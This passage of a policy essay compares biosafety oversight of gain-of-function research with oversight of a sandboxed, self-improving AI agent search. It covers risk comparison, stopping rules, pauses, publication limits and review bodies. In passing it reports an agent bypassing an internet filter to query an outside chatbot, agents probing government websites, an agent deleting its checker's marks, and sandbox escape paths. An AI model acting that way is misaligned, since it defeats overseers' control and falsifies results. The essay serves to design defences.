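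Multiplying together the chances that each of the sandbox's protections fails would repeat Fouchier's mistake. The team might estimate a one in 100 chance each that an agent finds a flaw, that the monitoring misses it, and that the network controls fail, and conclude that the chance of all three is one in a million. But an agent clever enough to find the flaw would probably also be better at avoiding the monitoring. And if there is a one in 1,000 chance that a researcher copies an agent to an ordinary laptop, that path alone is a thousand times more likely than the one the team calculated.

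The comparison with safer methods has more data behind it. On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did no better than the best open-source agent designed by people, so on that measure its search produced nothing that programmers could not already do. A supporter could fairly reply that the search needed less human effort, that its improvements carried over to other language models, and that a longer run might go further. The team might add that open-ended search exists to find things people would miss, which would answer Lipsitch and Inglesby's argument about unforeseen benefits. But if the search produces more surprises than other methods, it may also produce more harmful ones, and the team has to count those too.

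When no one can estimate the probability of a harm, the committee can ask what probability would change its decision. Suppose it values the run at $10 million more than the best alternative, and thinks an escape would cost $1 billion on average. The run is worth approving only if the chance of an escape is below 1%. Inspectors might reasonably conclude that the chance is that low after examining a computer with no network connection. If the average cost were $100 billion, the chance would have to be below one in 10,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for agents that do not exist yet. This method therefore helps with moderate harms but is nearly useless for catastrophic ones, unless the committee can also limit the damage, for example by keeping passwords and payment accounts out of the agents' reach.

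### Two designs for the same search

Gryphon's comparative method offers the committee more. Suppose the team could run the search in either of two ways. Write p for the chance of an escape, s for the chance that the agent survives outside and d for the damage. The ratio of the two risks is

(p₁ × s₁ × d₁) / (p₂ × s₂ × d₂)

If both designs produce the same kinds of agent, s and d are roughly the same for each design and cancel out of the comparison. The committee then only has to judge which design is more likely to let an agent escape, and it can often do so without knowing either probability.

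| Change to the design | Effect on the search | Effect on risk | Can the committee choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the scorer on a separate machine | Almost none | Lower | Yes, it should require the change |
| Run the language model inside the sealed room | Same search, higher cost | Lower | Yes, if the team can afford the hardware |
| Stop after 1,000 agents | Probably a weaker final agent | Probably lower | Only by valuing what the run gives up |
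| Remove the archive | Much weaker agents, judging by earlier results | Unclear | No |

The first two changes leave the search mostly unchanged, so the unknown terms cancel, but the last two affect which agents the search produces. A weaker agent may be less able to survive outside, but a search without an archive could also produce strange designs, and nobody knows how s and d would change. Gryphon could compare viruses more confidently because its analysts specified each modified virus's property.

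The committee would also need to choose its baseline carefully, as the 1918 virus case showed. Almost any sandbox looks safe compared with one that has an open internet connection. The options compared should include paying programmers to improve the agent by hand, because comparing two versions of the same search can show which is safer but not whether either is worth running.

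## Stopping rules, pauses and limits on publication

Even after carefully comparing two designs, a committee may approve a project that goes wrong. It can prepare for this by specifying which results would require the researchers to stop. Officials can also halt a whole class of research while they work out new rules, or try to prevent the publication of a dangerous result. Biologists have tried all three measures, and much of their experience has been discouraging.

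### The growth limit on EcoHealth's grant

In May 2014 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, gave a five-year grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, to study the risk of bat coronaviruses spreading to people. EcoHealth paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China to do the laboratory work. The US pause on funding for some gain-of-function research began that October, and in May 2016 NIAID asked EcoHealth whether the project fell under it.

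EcoHealth replied that the hybrid viruses it planned to study were highly unlikely to be dangerous. According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), EcoHealth also offered to stop work on any hybrid that grew more than a set amount or grew better in human airway cells. NIAID decided that the pause did not apply. It made the growth limit a condition of the grant but left out the criterion about airway cells.

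The limit was "1 log" above the parent strain, which means a factor of ten:

log₁₀(growth of hybrid / growth of parent) > 1

A hybrid that grew eight times as much as its parent would score 0.9 and pass. One that grew 20 times as much would score 1.3, and EcoHealth would have to stop all experiments with it and send NIAID the data. Some critics have complained that EcoHealth wrote its own rule. An NIH spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, that NIH had already used similar wording in other coronavirus projects in 2015 and 2016.

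The condition changed from one award notice to the next.

| Award notice | Trigger | What EcoHealth had to do |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | More than tenfold growth over the parent strain | Stop experiments with the virus and send the data |
| May 2017 | NIAID left the condition out by mistake | Nothing stated |
| June 2018 | More than tenfold growth compared with wild strains | Notify NIAID immediately. Further work might need review by HHS |

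In the project's fifth year, which began in June 2018, the notice no longer required a halt. In its report on that year, EcoHealth wrote that mice infected with a hybrid virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH (2021) told Congress that the researchers had neither expected this result nor set out to produce it. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, put the amount of hybrid virus at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of the original (3 to 4 logs). EcoHealth denies that the experiment showed enhanced growth. The condition did not specify how or when to measure growth, which made that argument possible.

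The report was due at the end of September 2019, but EcoHealth submitted it on 3 August 2021, more than two years after the project year had ended. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) found that NIH should have asked for the overdue report within 30 days but did not do so until July 2021. By then NIH had renewed the grant, suspended it, and corresponded with EcoHealth about it for more than a year.

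EcoHealth's main defence is that its fifth-year report described the same experiment as the fourth-year report it submitted in April 2018. NIH's reviewers thought the reports probably described different experiments. They asked for the original laboratory notebooks to settle the question, but the Wuhan institute never supplied them.

Even if EcoHealth is right, an annual report is a poor substitute for immediate notification. The HHS Office of Inspector General, which did not judge the science, agreed with NIH on that point but found no evidence that NIH had ever defined how or how quickly EcoHealth should give notice. If EcoHealth's account is right, NIH had the result in April 2018 and failed to recognise it. The experiment would also have taken place in the year when the award notice lacked the condition, although HHS maintains that the condition applied throughout.

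EcoHealth has a weaker excuse for the late report. It said NIH's online system had locked it out, but NIH's records showed no lockout and showed EcoHealth using the system on 72 days over the two years. House Oversight Democrats found an email from September 2019 in which EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, told colleagues he still had to finish and send the report. They also found no evidence that the grant's research had created the virus that causes COVID-19, though they noted that their analysis was incomplete because of the missing notebooks. NIH says the viruses it knew of were too distantly related to that virus to have become it. In 2023, HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five.

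The trigger was fairly good because it used a number and did not require anyone to predict which hybrid would grow or why. But the people who had to report the result depended on a subcontractor for the data and had an interest in continuing the work. When the report failed to arrive, the work continued. A better rule would have treated a missing report as a reason to halt.

### Halting at once and reporting within 24 hours

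The July 2026 U.S. policy requires the lead scientist to halt research immediately if, at any point, it may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The scientist must then notify the funding agency, the institution's review committee and its designated contact within 24 hours. This duty applies whether or not the national body has reviewed the project. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such research can lose current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

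The duty is milder for research that turns out to be only potential DGOF research. Such research "should be halted" while the scientist and the committee prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits, but there is no 24-hour deadline.

A deadline in hours is a clear improvement on the EcoHealth condition. The trigger is arguably worse, because a scientist has to decide whether a surprising result could seriously harm society, whereas EcoHealth only had to compare two measurements. The deadline is also hard to enforce if nobody can say when the scientist should have recognised the danger. A funding agency could use both, with a numerical limit for each project and the general duty for results that the limit doesn't cover.

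### Four pauses in biology

A stopping rule affects one project, while a pause affects every project of a certain kind, including many that have given no sign of trouble.

| Pause | Scope | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg letter, July 1974 | Voluntary, worldwide. Some recombinant DNA experiments, including those that gave bacteria new toxin genes or drug resistance | 7 months | The Asilomar conference agreed on containment rules |
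| H5N1 moratorium, January 2012 | Voluntary, worldwide. Work on making H5N1 bird flu spread better between mammals | 12 months, against a planned 60 days | The scientists declared it over where governments had settled their rules |
| US funding pause, October 2014 | New federal money for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air in mammals | 3 years and 2 months | HHS issued the P3CO framework |
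| US suspension, May 2025 | Federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research on any pathogen | 17 months by October 2026 | Still in force |

The 1974 pause was the shortest, partly because Berg and his co-signatories called for a conference at the same time, which gave scientists a deadline for producing an alternative. Participants at Asilomar learned that they could make the work much safer by building weakened bacteria, but they learned very little about the danger itself. In their statement, Berg and colleagues wrote that nothing was known about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms. This was unsurprising, since scientists had spent seven months avoiding many of the experiments most likely to tell them.

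The H5N1 moratorium had a similar limitation. Fouchier, Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin and 37 other flu researchers announced it in January 2012 to give governments and the public time to discuss the work. That year, the World Health Organization issued laboratory safety guidance and the US government introduced its first DURC policy. The researchers ended the moratorium in January 2013, but said that those with American funding should wait until US officials had set their conditions. By then, people had learned more about how to regulate the experiments, but the debate over accident rates came later.

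Officials used the 2014 pause to commission evidence, and the main results were Gryphon's risk assessment and NSABB's recommendations. It was the only one of the four pauses to produce a large new study of risk. The study took more than a year, and officials then needed almost two more to turn the recommendations into a review process. The EcoHealth grant shows that a pause also needs someone to decide what it covers. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, treats that grant as gain-of-function work that NIH kept funding despite the pause. NIAID had decided, after asking the grant-holder, that the pause did not cover the research.

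Officials had the same difficulty in 2025, when NIH suspended 40 existing projects in July under the president's order. Britschgi reports that many involved bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, accused the NIH staff in charge of virology of failing to report their projects. NIH said it strongly supported the order. Whoever is right, extending a pause won't correct its scope if it includes low-risk fungi but leaves out bird flu.

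The replacement policy was due on 2 September 2025 and came out on 20 July 2026. The suspension continued because NIH and the other agencies still had to publish guidance and set up the national review body. The body is due by 18 October 2026. The guidance is due by 17 November according to one part of the policy and by mid-January 2027 according to another.

The effect of a missed deadline depends on what happens by default. If officials are late in 2026, the research stays suspended, which hurts scientists and patients who might benefit from the work. When EcoHealth was late in 2019, the funding continued. Reviewers who want a deadline to be met should consider who would be hurt if it were missed, and whether those people can do anything to prevent that.

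### Reviewing the H5N1 papers after the results existed

The two H5N1 experiments also became the best-known test of limits on publication. NIH had helped fund both, but nobody had reviewed them for security risks before they began. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. By the time the US government asked NSABB for advice that autumn, he had submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

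In December, NSABB recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the details would be able to get them separately, but no system for sharing them existed. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in every country where bird flu was a threat, and US export and public-records laws made a restricted version hard to arrange.

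NSABB met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. It reversed its advice on both, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for publication of the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. Fouchier needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could send his revised paper to *Science*, and the government granted it in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

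The board had respectable reasons for the change. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air did not die of it, though earlier accounts had led many people to think they did. The board also heard that the findings could help officials watch for dangerous mutations in nature, and it had seen how hard restricted sharing would be. But Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH that its staff had arranged the agenda and speakers to produce that result.

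Osterholm's complaint is difficult to assess from outside, but the timing would have put pressure on any board. The researchers had already done the work, many colleagues knew the main finding, and two journals were waiting. Withholding details could slow someone who wanted to repeat the experiments, but it could not hide that the researchers had succeeded. A reviewer consulted in 2009 could have changed the experiments or agreed with the scientists on what they would publish.

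Under the July 2026 policy, part of this decision comes earlier. A plan for reducing a project's risks can require scientists to alert a journal before submitting a paper, and the funder can make limits on sharing information a condition of the grant. The U.S. government leaves journals free to decide, but it suggests that they consider setting up a review procedure and says that editors could examine papers on potential DGOF research more strictly than usual.

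### AI training pauses in 2026

AI companies paused their own work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, after the break-ins described earlier. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, paused the training environments it considered riskier.

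OpenAI paused again in September. During a training run on 20 September, an agent got past a filter meant to limit its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). The filter bypass and the earlier probing may both have contributed.

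OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. It had not announced a restart by 7 October.

These pauses were faster than those in biology. OpenAI could stop a training run within days of an incident, whereas NIH took nearly three years to get a late report and end its funding of the Wuhan laboratory. A company can also save a model and resume later from the same point, so a short halt disrupts the research less than it would an experiment with live animals. However, idle computers are expensive, and rivals may continue their own work during a pause.

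The restart condition is the weak part, because outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI is confident or whether it ought to be. The September incident happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run in August. The incident may have involved a different run, so it doesn't prove that the restart was premature, but it is a reason to want a condition that someone else can verify. The 2025 suspension of biological research has been slow and badly targeted, but anyone can check whether the national review body exists.

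In September OpenAI also said that frontier training runs, those that produce the most capable models, should require safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have required them for decades. For a training run, the developer would have to make the argument before the model existed. This would be a form of advance review, in which the developer has to justify starting the run rather than someone having to justify a pause.

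The test project's team could not write a safety case about its final agent, but the team could argue that the sandbox would hold for a certain time after something went wrong and that the run would stop within that time. This argument depends on how quickly the stopping rules work.

### How many agents run before anyone decides

The number of agents produced between a trigger and a human decision is

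N = r × (d + h)

where r is the number of new agents a day, d is the time in days before somebody notices, and h is the time that person or committee takes to decide. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, r was about 5.7. A faster version of the test project might make one every ten minutes, or even every ten seconds. The table gives N for a run of 5,000 agents.

| Total delay | One every 4.2 hours | One every 10 minutes | One every 10 seconds |
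|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 or 1 | 6 | 360 |
| 24 hours | 6 | 144 | All 5,000 |
| 3 days (a long weekend) | 17 | 432 | All 5,000 |
| 90 days | 514 | All 5,000 | All 5,000 |

A 24-hour rule like the one in the July 2026 policy would work well at the original pace, but at one agent every ten seconds, the whole run would take about 14 hours and end before the notice was due.

The number of agents that inherit the problem matters more than the total number of agents. Suppose the archive holds 100 agents, one of them has just gained a forbidden ability, and the ability makes an agent twice as likely to become a parent. If every new agent joins the archive, the number with the ability grows roughly with the square of the archive's size. At one new agent every ten minutes, the archive grows from 100 to 244 agents during a day's delay, and the number with the ability grows from one to about six,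 or (244/100)². At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, a day's delay would probably add no agents with the ability.

Human decisions are thus quick enough for a slow run but not for a fast one. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests more broadly that the ways human scientists coordinate, such as trust, meetings and informal conversation, may be too slow for research by AI agents.

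### Draft rules for the test project

A program can stop the run by itself if the trigger is a yes-or-no fact that it can check. Other triggers need a person.

| Trigger | What stops | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to reach an address that is not on the approved list | The whole run | Yes |
| The log has a gap, or a file used for checking has changed | The whole run | Yes |
| A separate machine cannot reproduce an agent's score | The agent and its descendants | Yes |
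| An agent passes a break-in exercise that every earlier agent failed | The whole run | Yes, if every agent takes the exercise |
| Text in a log seems meant to influence the model that reads it | The agent and its descendants | A program can hold the agent, but a person must judge the text |
| More than 10 of the last 100 agents have abilities the committee did not predict | The next block of agents | No |
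| Someone on the team sees behaviour that looks dangerous and fits no other rule | The whole run | No |
| The committee has not approved another block | The whole run | Yes |

The final rule exists because of what happened with EcoHealth's report. The run stops after 100 agents unless somebody acts to continue it, so a late report or an inattentive committee leads to a halt. This rule is also the only automatic one that could stop a kind of harm nobody has described, although as many as 99 more agents might run after the harm first occurs.

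The program that enforces these rules has to run on a machine the agents cannot change. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the marks that its checker relied on, and an agent in the test project could similarly tamper with an alarm within its reach. The team should also wait until the automatic checks on each new agent have finished before letting it become a parent. An agent with a detected problem would then have no descendants, however fast the run was going.

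Automatic rules produce false alarms. If the checks wrongly flag 1% of agents, a run of 5,000 will have about 50 false alarms. If each one stops the whole run for three days, the team loses 150 days. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, the run would take almost two and a half years without false alarms, and the lost days would add about a sixth. A run with one agent every ten minutes should take 35 days, and the false alarms would make it more than five times as long. The team would soon want to raise the thresholds, and it might be right to do so. To limit these delays, some of the rules stop only one agent and its descendants.

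The committee should write the restart conditions before the first generation, when nobody yet has a promising agent to protect. It could use something like this:

When the whole run halts, the team gives the committee the raw log within 24 hours. The run may restart once the team has found the cause and someone outside the team has reproduced the event in a copy of the sandbox and confirmed that the repair prevents it. It restarts from the last archive saved before the event. If nobody can find the cause, the run does not restart.

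Restoring a saved archive, an option biologists don't have once an organism has escaped, works only for what is still inside the sandbox. An agent that has copied itself elsewhere will keep running, so the first rule in the table has to take effect as soon as an agent attempts a connection.

The team should also agree in advance on what it may publish, since the H5N1 dispute shows how hard it is to decide once the results exist. It could publish scores, the number of halts and a description of every incident. Other teams need to know about failures in order to avoid them, so Zhang and colleagues helped the field by describing the agent that cheated its checker. The code and the full log would stay private until the committee had examined a frozen agent.

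Some descriptions would still give away too much. If the run found a simple trick that made agents far better at breaking into computers, one sentence might be enough for a competent programmer to copy it, and leaving out the code would achieve little. In biology or chemistry, somebody usually has to make and test a discovery before it can do harm. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI systems to generate hypotheses at almost no cost while physical testing stays slow and expensive, so a review before laboratory work begins could still catch a dangerous idea after it was public. An agent made of code needs no laboratory, so for the test project the decision to publish may be the last chance to prevent harm.

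## Who reviews and who is bound

The person who decides what a dangerous result means for a project may want the project to continue. American biology has relied on five kinds of reviewer, from the scientist who runs the experiment to a national body that officials ordered in July 2026.

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it publishes | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
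| Lead scientist | Nobody, since the role comes with the project | Everything | Scientific papers | Wants the work to go ahead |
| Institutional biosafety committee | The institution | Its own scientists' applications | Minutes, online since June 2025 | The institution benefits from the grant |
| NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, 1974–2019 | Federal health officials | Proposed rule changes and unusual experiments | Open meetings and published advice | Many members used the technique |
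| P3CO panel, from 2017 | HHS | Proposals that a funding agency refers to it | Brief summaries | HHS also pays for the research, through NIH |
| National review body, ordered in July 2026 | The federal funding agencies | Potential DGOF proposals and scientists' attestations | An annual report | Funders choose who reviews their grants |

### From the scientist to the national body

The lead scientist knows the project best and has the most to lose if it stops. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, says the July 2026 policy puts responsibility squarely on that person. Every later check depends on what the scientist writes down.

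The next check is the biosafety committee, which under the NIH Guidelines must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution. Institutions must report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and some exposures immediately, according to a comparison of old and new rules by NIH (2026). The public can get these reports through freedom-of-information requests.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines and cover all laboratory biohazards, including naturally occurring germs that cause human disease. Institutions would have to post every incident report online, even those too minor to send to NIH. A single committee member could approve some low-risk experiments, which should leave the full committee more time for difficult ones. The public can comment until 19 October 2026.

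The July 2026 policy requires a separate institutional committee for potential DGOF research. Its members must be scientifically qualified and free of conflicts, and the U.S. government encourages but does not require institutions to include local residents. Institutions can therefore leave residents out, as one Texas university did under the earlier rules. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), approved in January, assigns the most dangerous research to the university's biosafety committee without its community members. Local residents therefore help review routine experiments but not the ones most likely to affect them. The university may have excluded them to preserve secrecy, though the policy suggests non-disclosure agreements for that purpose. One charter doesn't show how common this arrangement is.

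The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee was the most open of the national reviewers. It began as a group of scientists, and in 1978 the government added more people from law, ethics and public life. Outsiders could watch it argue and vote, as they did when it rejected the proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. In later decades it also discussed gene therapy trials in public. NIH ended those reviews in 2019 and gave the committee a new name and a broader advisory role. The committee's independence was always limited because it advised NIH, which paid for much of the research.

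The P3CO panel, which judged projects against the eight criteria described earlier, worked in private, and HHS did not publish its members' names. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public debate about how a virus could become more dangerous might help someone make such a virus. But that doesn't explain why the public could not know the members' professions. The 2024 policy would have kept a similar arrangement. COGR, an association of research universities, told its members that a department-level HHS committee would have to approve research in the riskiest category.

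The panel also saw only what funding agencies sent it. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* uses released government emails to describe this earlier stage during the 2014–2017 pause. An ad hoc committee of NIH scientists considered whether a proposal for coronavirus work in Wuhan needed stricter scrutiny. Some members had concerns, but after an informal discussion among the funder's staff, the committee let the work proceed without further review. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group that has long criticised this research, and its conclusion that the committee relied on assumptions is its own reading of the emails.

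### The body ordered in July 2026

The new national body will include officials and experts from fields such as microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity. The policy requires the members' names and confirmation that they have no conflicts of interest, but has no provision on whether to make the names public. The body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information. In a declared emergency, or if research is critical to national security, agency heads can request a review within 30 days.

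The policy calls the body an "independent third-party" reviewer, although the funding agencies set it up and make the final decision on each grant. The Risky Research Review Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a separate agency whose reviewers would be more independent of NIH but not of the White House, because the president would appoint its nine members. They would include five scientists and two national security experts from outside government.

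The policy gives agencies 90 days to establish the body and 120 days to publish guidance, as NIH noted in July. Counting from the policy's date, the deadlines are 18 October and 17 November 2026. They would fall eight days later if counted from 28 July, when, according to Cobb, the White House released the policy. In early October there was no public sign of the body or the guidance.

Institutions have already had one long period of confusion about which policy applies. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the president ordered it replaced the day before. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered. The Texas charter of January 2026 still cites the government's policy on dual use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

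### How well the reviewers have performed

Researchers have more often studied whether biosafety committees follow the rules than whether they make good decisions. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked nearly 400 committees for their minutes. Its report, *Mandate for Failure*, described committees that sent nothing useful, rarely met or approved projects with little sign of discussion. In a 2008 article in *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, Margaret Race and Edward Hammond, who had run the Sunshine Project's survey, also found persistent failures to follow NIH's rules.

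A committee can discuss research carefully and still keep thin minutes, and Hammond was a critic of the system before he collected the data. But a committee that rarely meets can't be reviewing much. The findings are about 20 years old. Now that minutes are online, someone could repeat the survey without writing to hundreds of universities. More recent evidence, such as the 2024 workshop that Gillum and colleagues described, concerns how well staff understand the rules and is also discouraging.

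The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the P3CO process in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Its auditors read policy documents, interviewed officials and others who knew the system, and compared the process with features that GAO considers necessary for effective oversight, such as independence, expertise and transparency.

GAO found that HHS had given funding agencies no standard for deciding when research was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen. Agencies could therefore interpret the phrase differently, and HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO also criticised how little HHS told researchers, Congress and the public about the panel's work. It recommended that HHS write a standard and release more non-sensitive information.

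GAO audited the design of the process but did not ask independent experts to review a sample of the proposals that agencies had kept back and judge how many should have gone to the panel. Its report therefore doesn't show whether the three projects the panel had received by then were nearly all of the dangerous ones or a small fraction. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reports similar complaints from members of NSABB, which HHS reconvened in 2022.

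Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee that American oversight of pathogen research is arguably the most rigorous in the world. She acknowledged that officials had developed each policy in reaction to the threat of the moment, but said that none of the policies was hasty. Her comparison may well be right, but it doesn't address GAO's findings, because GAO assessed the system against standards of good oversight, not against other countries.

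### Attestations, audits and penalties

The 2026 policy is meant to make scientists and institutions take the first decision seriously. An official at the institution must certify, under penalty of law, that each application is accurate, and the funding agency checks the lead scientist's written attestation. The national body also randomly audits up to 25% of negative attestations each year.

Grant terms must provide for the loss of funding and the bans of up to five years described earlier. They must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that this could expose institutions to liability under the False Claims Act. Under that law, someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss,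 and a whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf can keep a share of the money recovered.

Under the False Claims Act, "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but not an honest mistake. The Act therefore strongly deters researchers from lying about an experiment but offers little remedy when they fail to foresee its result.

The audits have a similar limit, because auditors read the same application as the scientist and may easily miss the same surprise. Suppose scientists sign 10,000 negative attestations in a year and 20 are wrong. A random audit of 2,500 would include about five of the wrong ones. If 1,000 of the projects involve pathogens and account for 16 of the mistakes, auditing just those projects would include all 16 with fewer than half as many audits. Either approach helps only if the auditors notice the mistakes.

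The penalties may not even persuade scientists to report doubtful cases. Imagine a scientist who cares only about keeping the project funded and expects a positive attestation to cost three months. A negative one costs nothing unless auditors select it, which has a 25% chance at most, and disagree with it, which would cost 60 months. If q is the chance that they disagree, the two choices are equally costly when

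0.25 × q × 60 = 3

which gives q = 0.2. Below a 20% chance of disagreement, this scientist does better by attesting that nothing is wrong. Real scientists also care about safety and their reputations, and the funding agency might catch the mistake first. But the calculation uses the highest audit rate and the longest ban, so the incentive could be weaker in practice. Faster reviews would help, because honesty would then cost less.

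### What federal money reaches

All these duties depend mainly on federal funding. Since 1976, American officials have preferred to attach conditions to grants because they can do so without a new law and most academic biologists need the money. The July 2026 policy extends these conditions further than earlier policies did but leaves large gaps.

| Where the work takes place | What the July 2026 policy requires |
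|---|---|
| A project with federal funding | No DGOF research, and national review for potential DGOF research |
| A privately funded project at an institution with federal life-science money | The institution evaluates the work and reports DGOF or potential DGOF research to its main federal funder once a year |
| A company with no federal money | Nothing, though the government strongly encourages equivalent checks |
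| A foreign laboratory using its own money | Nothing |
| Purely computational research | No prohibition, unless it involves a country, institution or person "of concern" |

A company that ignores the encouragement may find it harder to get federal money later, but this matters little if it never seeks any. Other laws still apply. Anyone in the United States who holds a listed "select agent" must register, whoever pays for the work. But no general American law requires a private laboratory to get approval before making an unlisted virus more dangerous.

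According to the policy, stopping all such research will take further legislation. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that an interagency group will explore options, including rules for privately funded work. NIH's draft biosafety policy would narrow one gap sooner by covering all biohazard research at any institution that receives NIH money, but it would not cover companies that receive none.

The US can withhold funding from research abroad. The policy bars federal money for life-science research in countries of concern and requires adequate oversight in other foreign countries. This would have affected the Dutch ferret experiments, which NIH helped to fund, but not the horsepox work in Canada.

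The computational exemption ends once a proposal includes plans to make a biological agent whose creation would count as DGOF or potential DGOF research. This limit is reasonable because a design cannot infect anyone and a wider rule would cover a lot of harmless software. However, someone other than the designer may make the organism, and that person may not have a federal grant.

The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined others the month before in calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Screening would apply when a design is made into physical material, regardless of who pays. If it worked, the computational exemption would be much less worrying.

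### The Boston University virus

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University reported that they had made a hybrid virus by combining the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. They wanted to know whether the spike explained why Omicron caused milder disease. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, compared with none for Omicron and all for the early strain. The mice were a type unusually vulnerable to the virus, so these rates are weak evidence of the danger to people.

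Newspapers reported that the university had created a deadly new virus. The university replied that the hybrid was less dangerous than the early strain. Both comparisons were correct, because the hybrid was much more harmful than Omicron but less harmful than the early strain. Whether a reviewer would have considered the virus "enhanced" therefore depended on the choice of baseline, which had also troubled NSABB's working group in the case of pandemic flu.

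The second dispute was about funding. The university's biosafety committee and Boston's public health commission had approved the work, but an official at NIAID told the health news site STAT that the agency should have heard about the experiment beforehand. NIAID had funded some of the laboratory's research, and the scientists' paper acknowledged the agency's grants. The university said it had paid for the experiment itself and that the federal money had gone towards tools the laboratory used.

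Two local bodies reviewed the hybrid in advance, and neither was required to consult a national one. They may have judged it correctly, but a university committee is poorly placed to reassure the public when it approves its own scientists' work based on its own interpretation of who funded it.

The July 2026 policy would settle only part of the argument. The university receives federal money, so it would have to evaluate the experiment regardless of who paid for it. If it found potential DGOF research and treated the work as privately funded, it would tell its main funder in an annual report, possibly after the experiment was over. The policy doesn't define how much federal help makes a project federally funded or specify which strain to use for comparison, so a well-meaning university could reach the same decision again.

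### Who defined the problem at Asilomar

The Boston argument took place almost entirely among scientists, universities and funders, a habit that critics trace to the 1975 Asilomar conference. The historian Susan Wright, the policy scholar Sheldon Krimsky and the bioethicist J. Benjamin Hurlbut have argued, in different ways, that the scientists at Asilomar defined the problem before anyone else could. They treated recombinant DNA as a question of laboratory safety, which made biologists the natural experts. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Nobody asked the public whether it wanted the research or who should benefit from it.

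Paul Berg defended the meeting in *Nature* in 2008. The organisers had only a few days, and he doubted that the participants could have agreed if they had also tried to settle ethics and weapons. He thought the scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the alarm about their own work and meeting with journalists present.

His defence explains why a narrow meeting succeeded, and it would be unfair to expect four days in California to settle the politics of genetic engineering. The criticism about misuse is harder to answer. The Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme at about that time, and the programme later used genetic engineering. Discussing misuse at Asilomar might not have changed the Soviet programme. But American oversight remained focused on accidents for decades, and the Fink report set out a system for reviewing research open to misuse only in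 2004.

### The citizens of Cambridge

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got to decide for themselves in 1976, when Harvard planned a P3 laboratory there. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, distrusted the university and held televised hearings. The city council asked for a temporary halt to the more hazardous experiments. The city also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a businessman, none of whom did recombinant DNA research.

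The board spent several months hearing from scientists on both sides and visiting laboratories. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research continue under the NIH Guidelines with some extra precautions, such as more testing of the bacteria and monitoring for escapes. In February the council passed an ordinance establishing a city committee to oversee the work.

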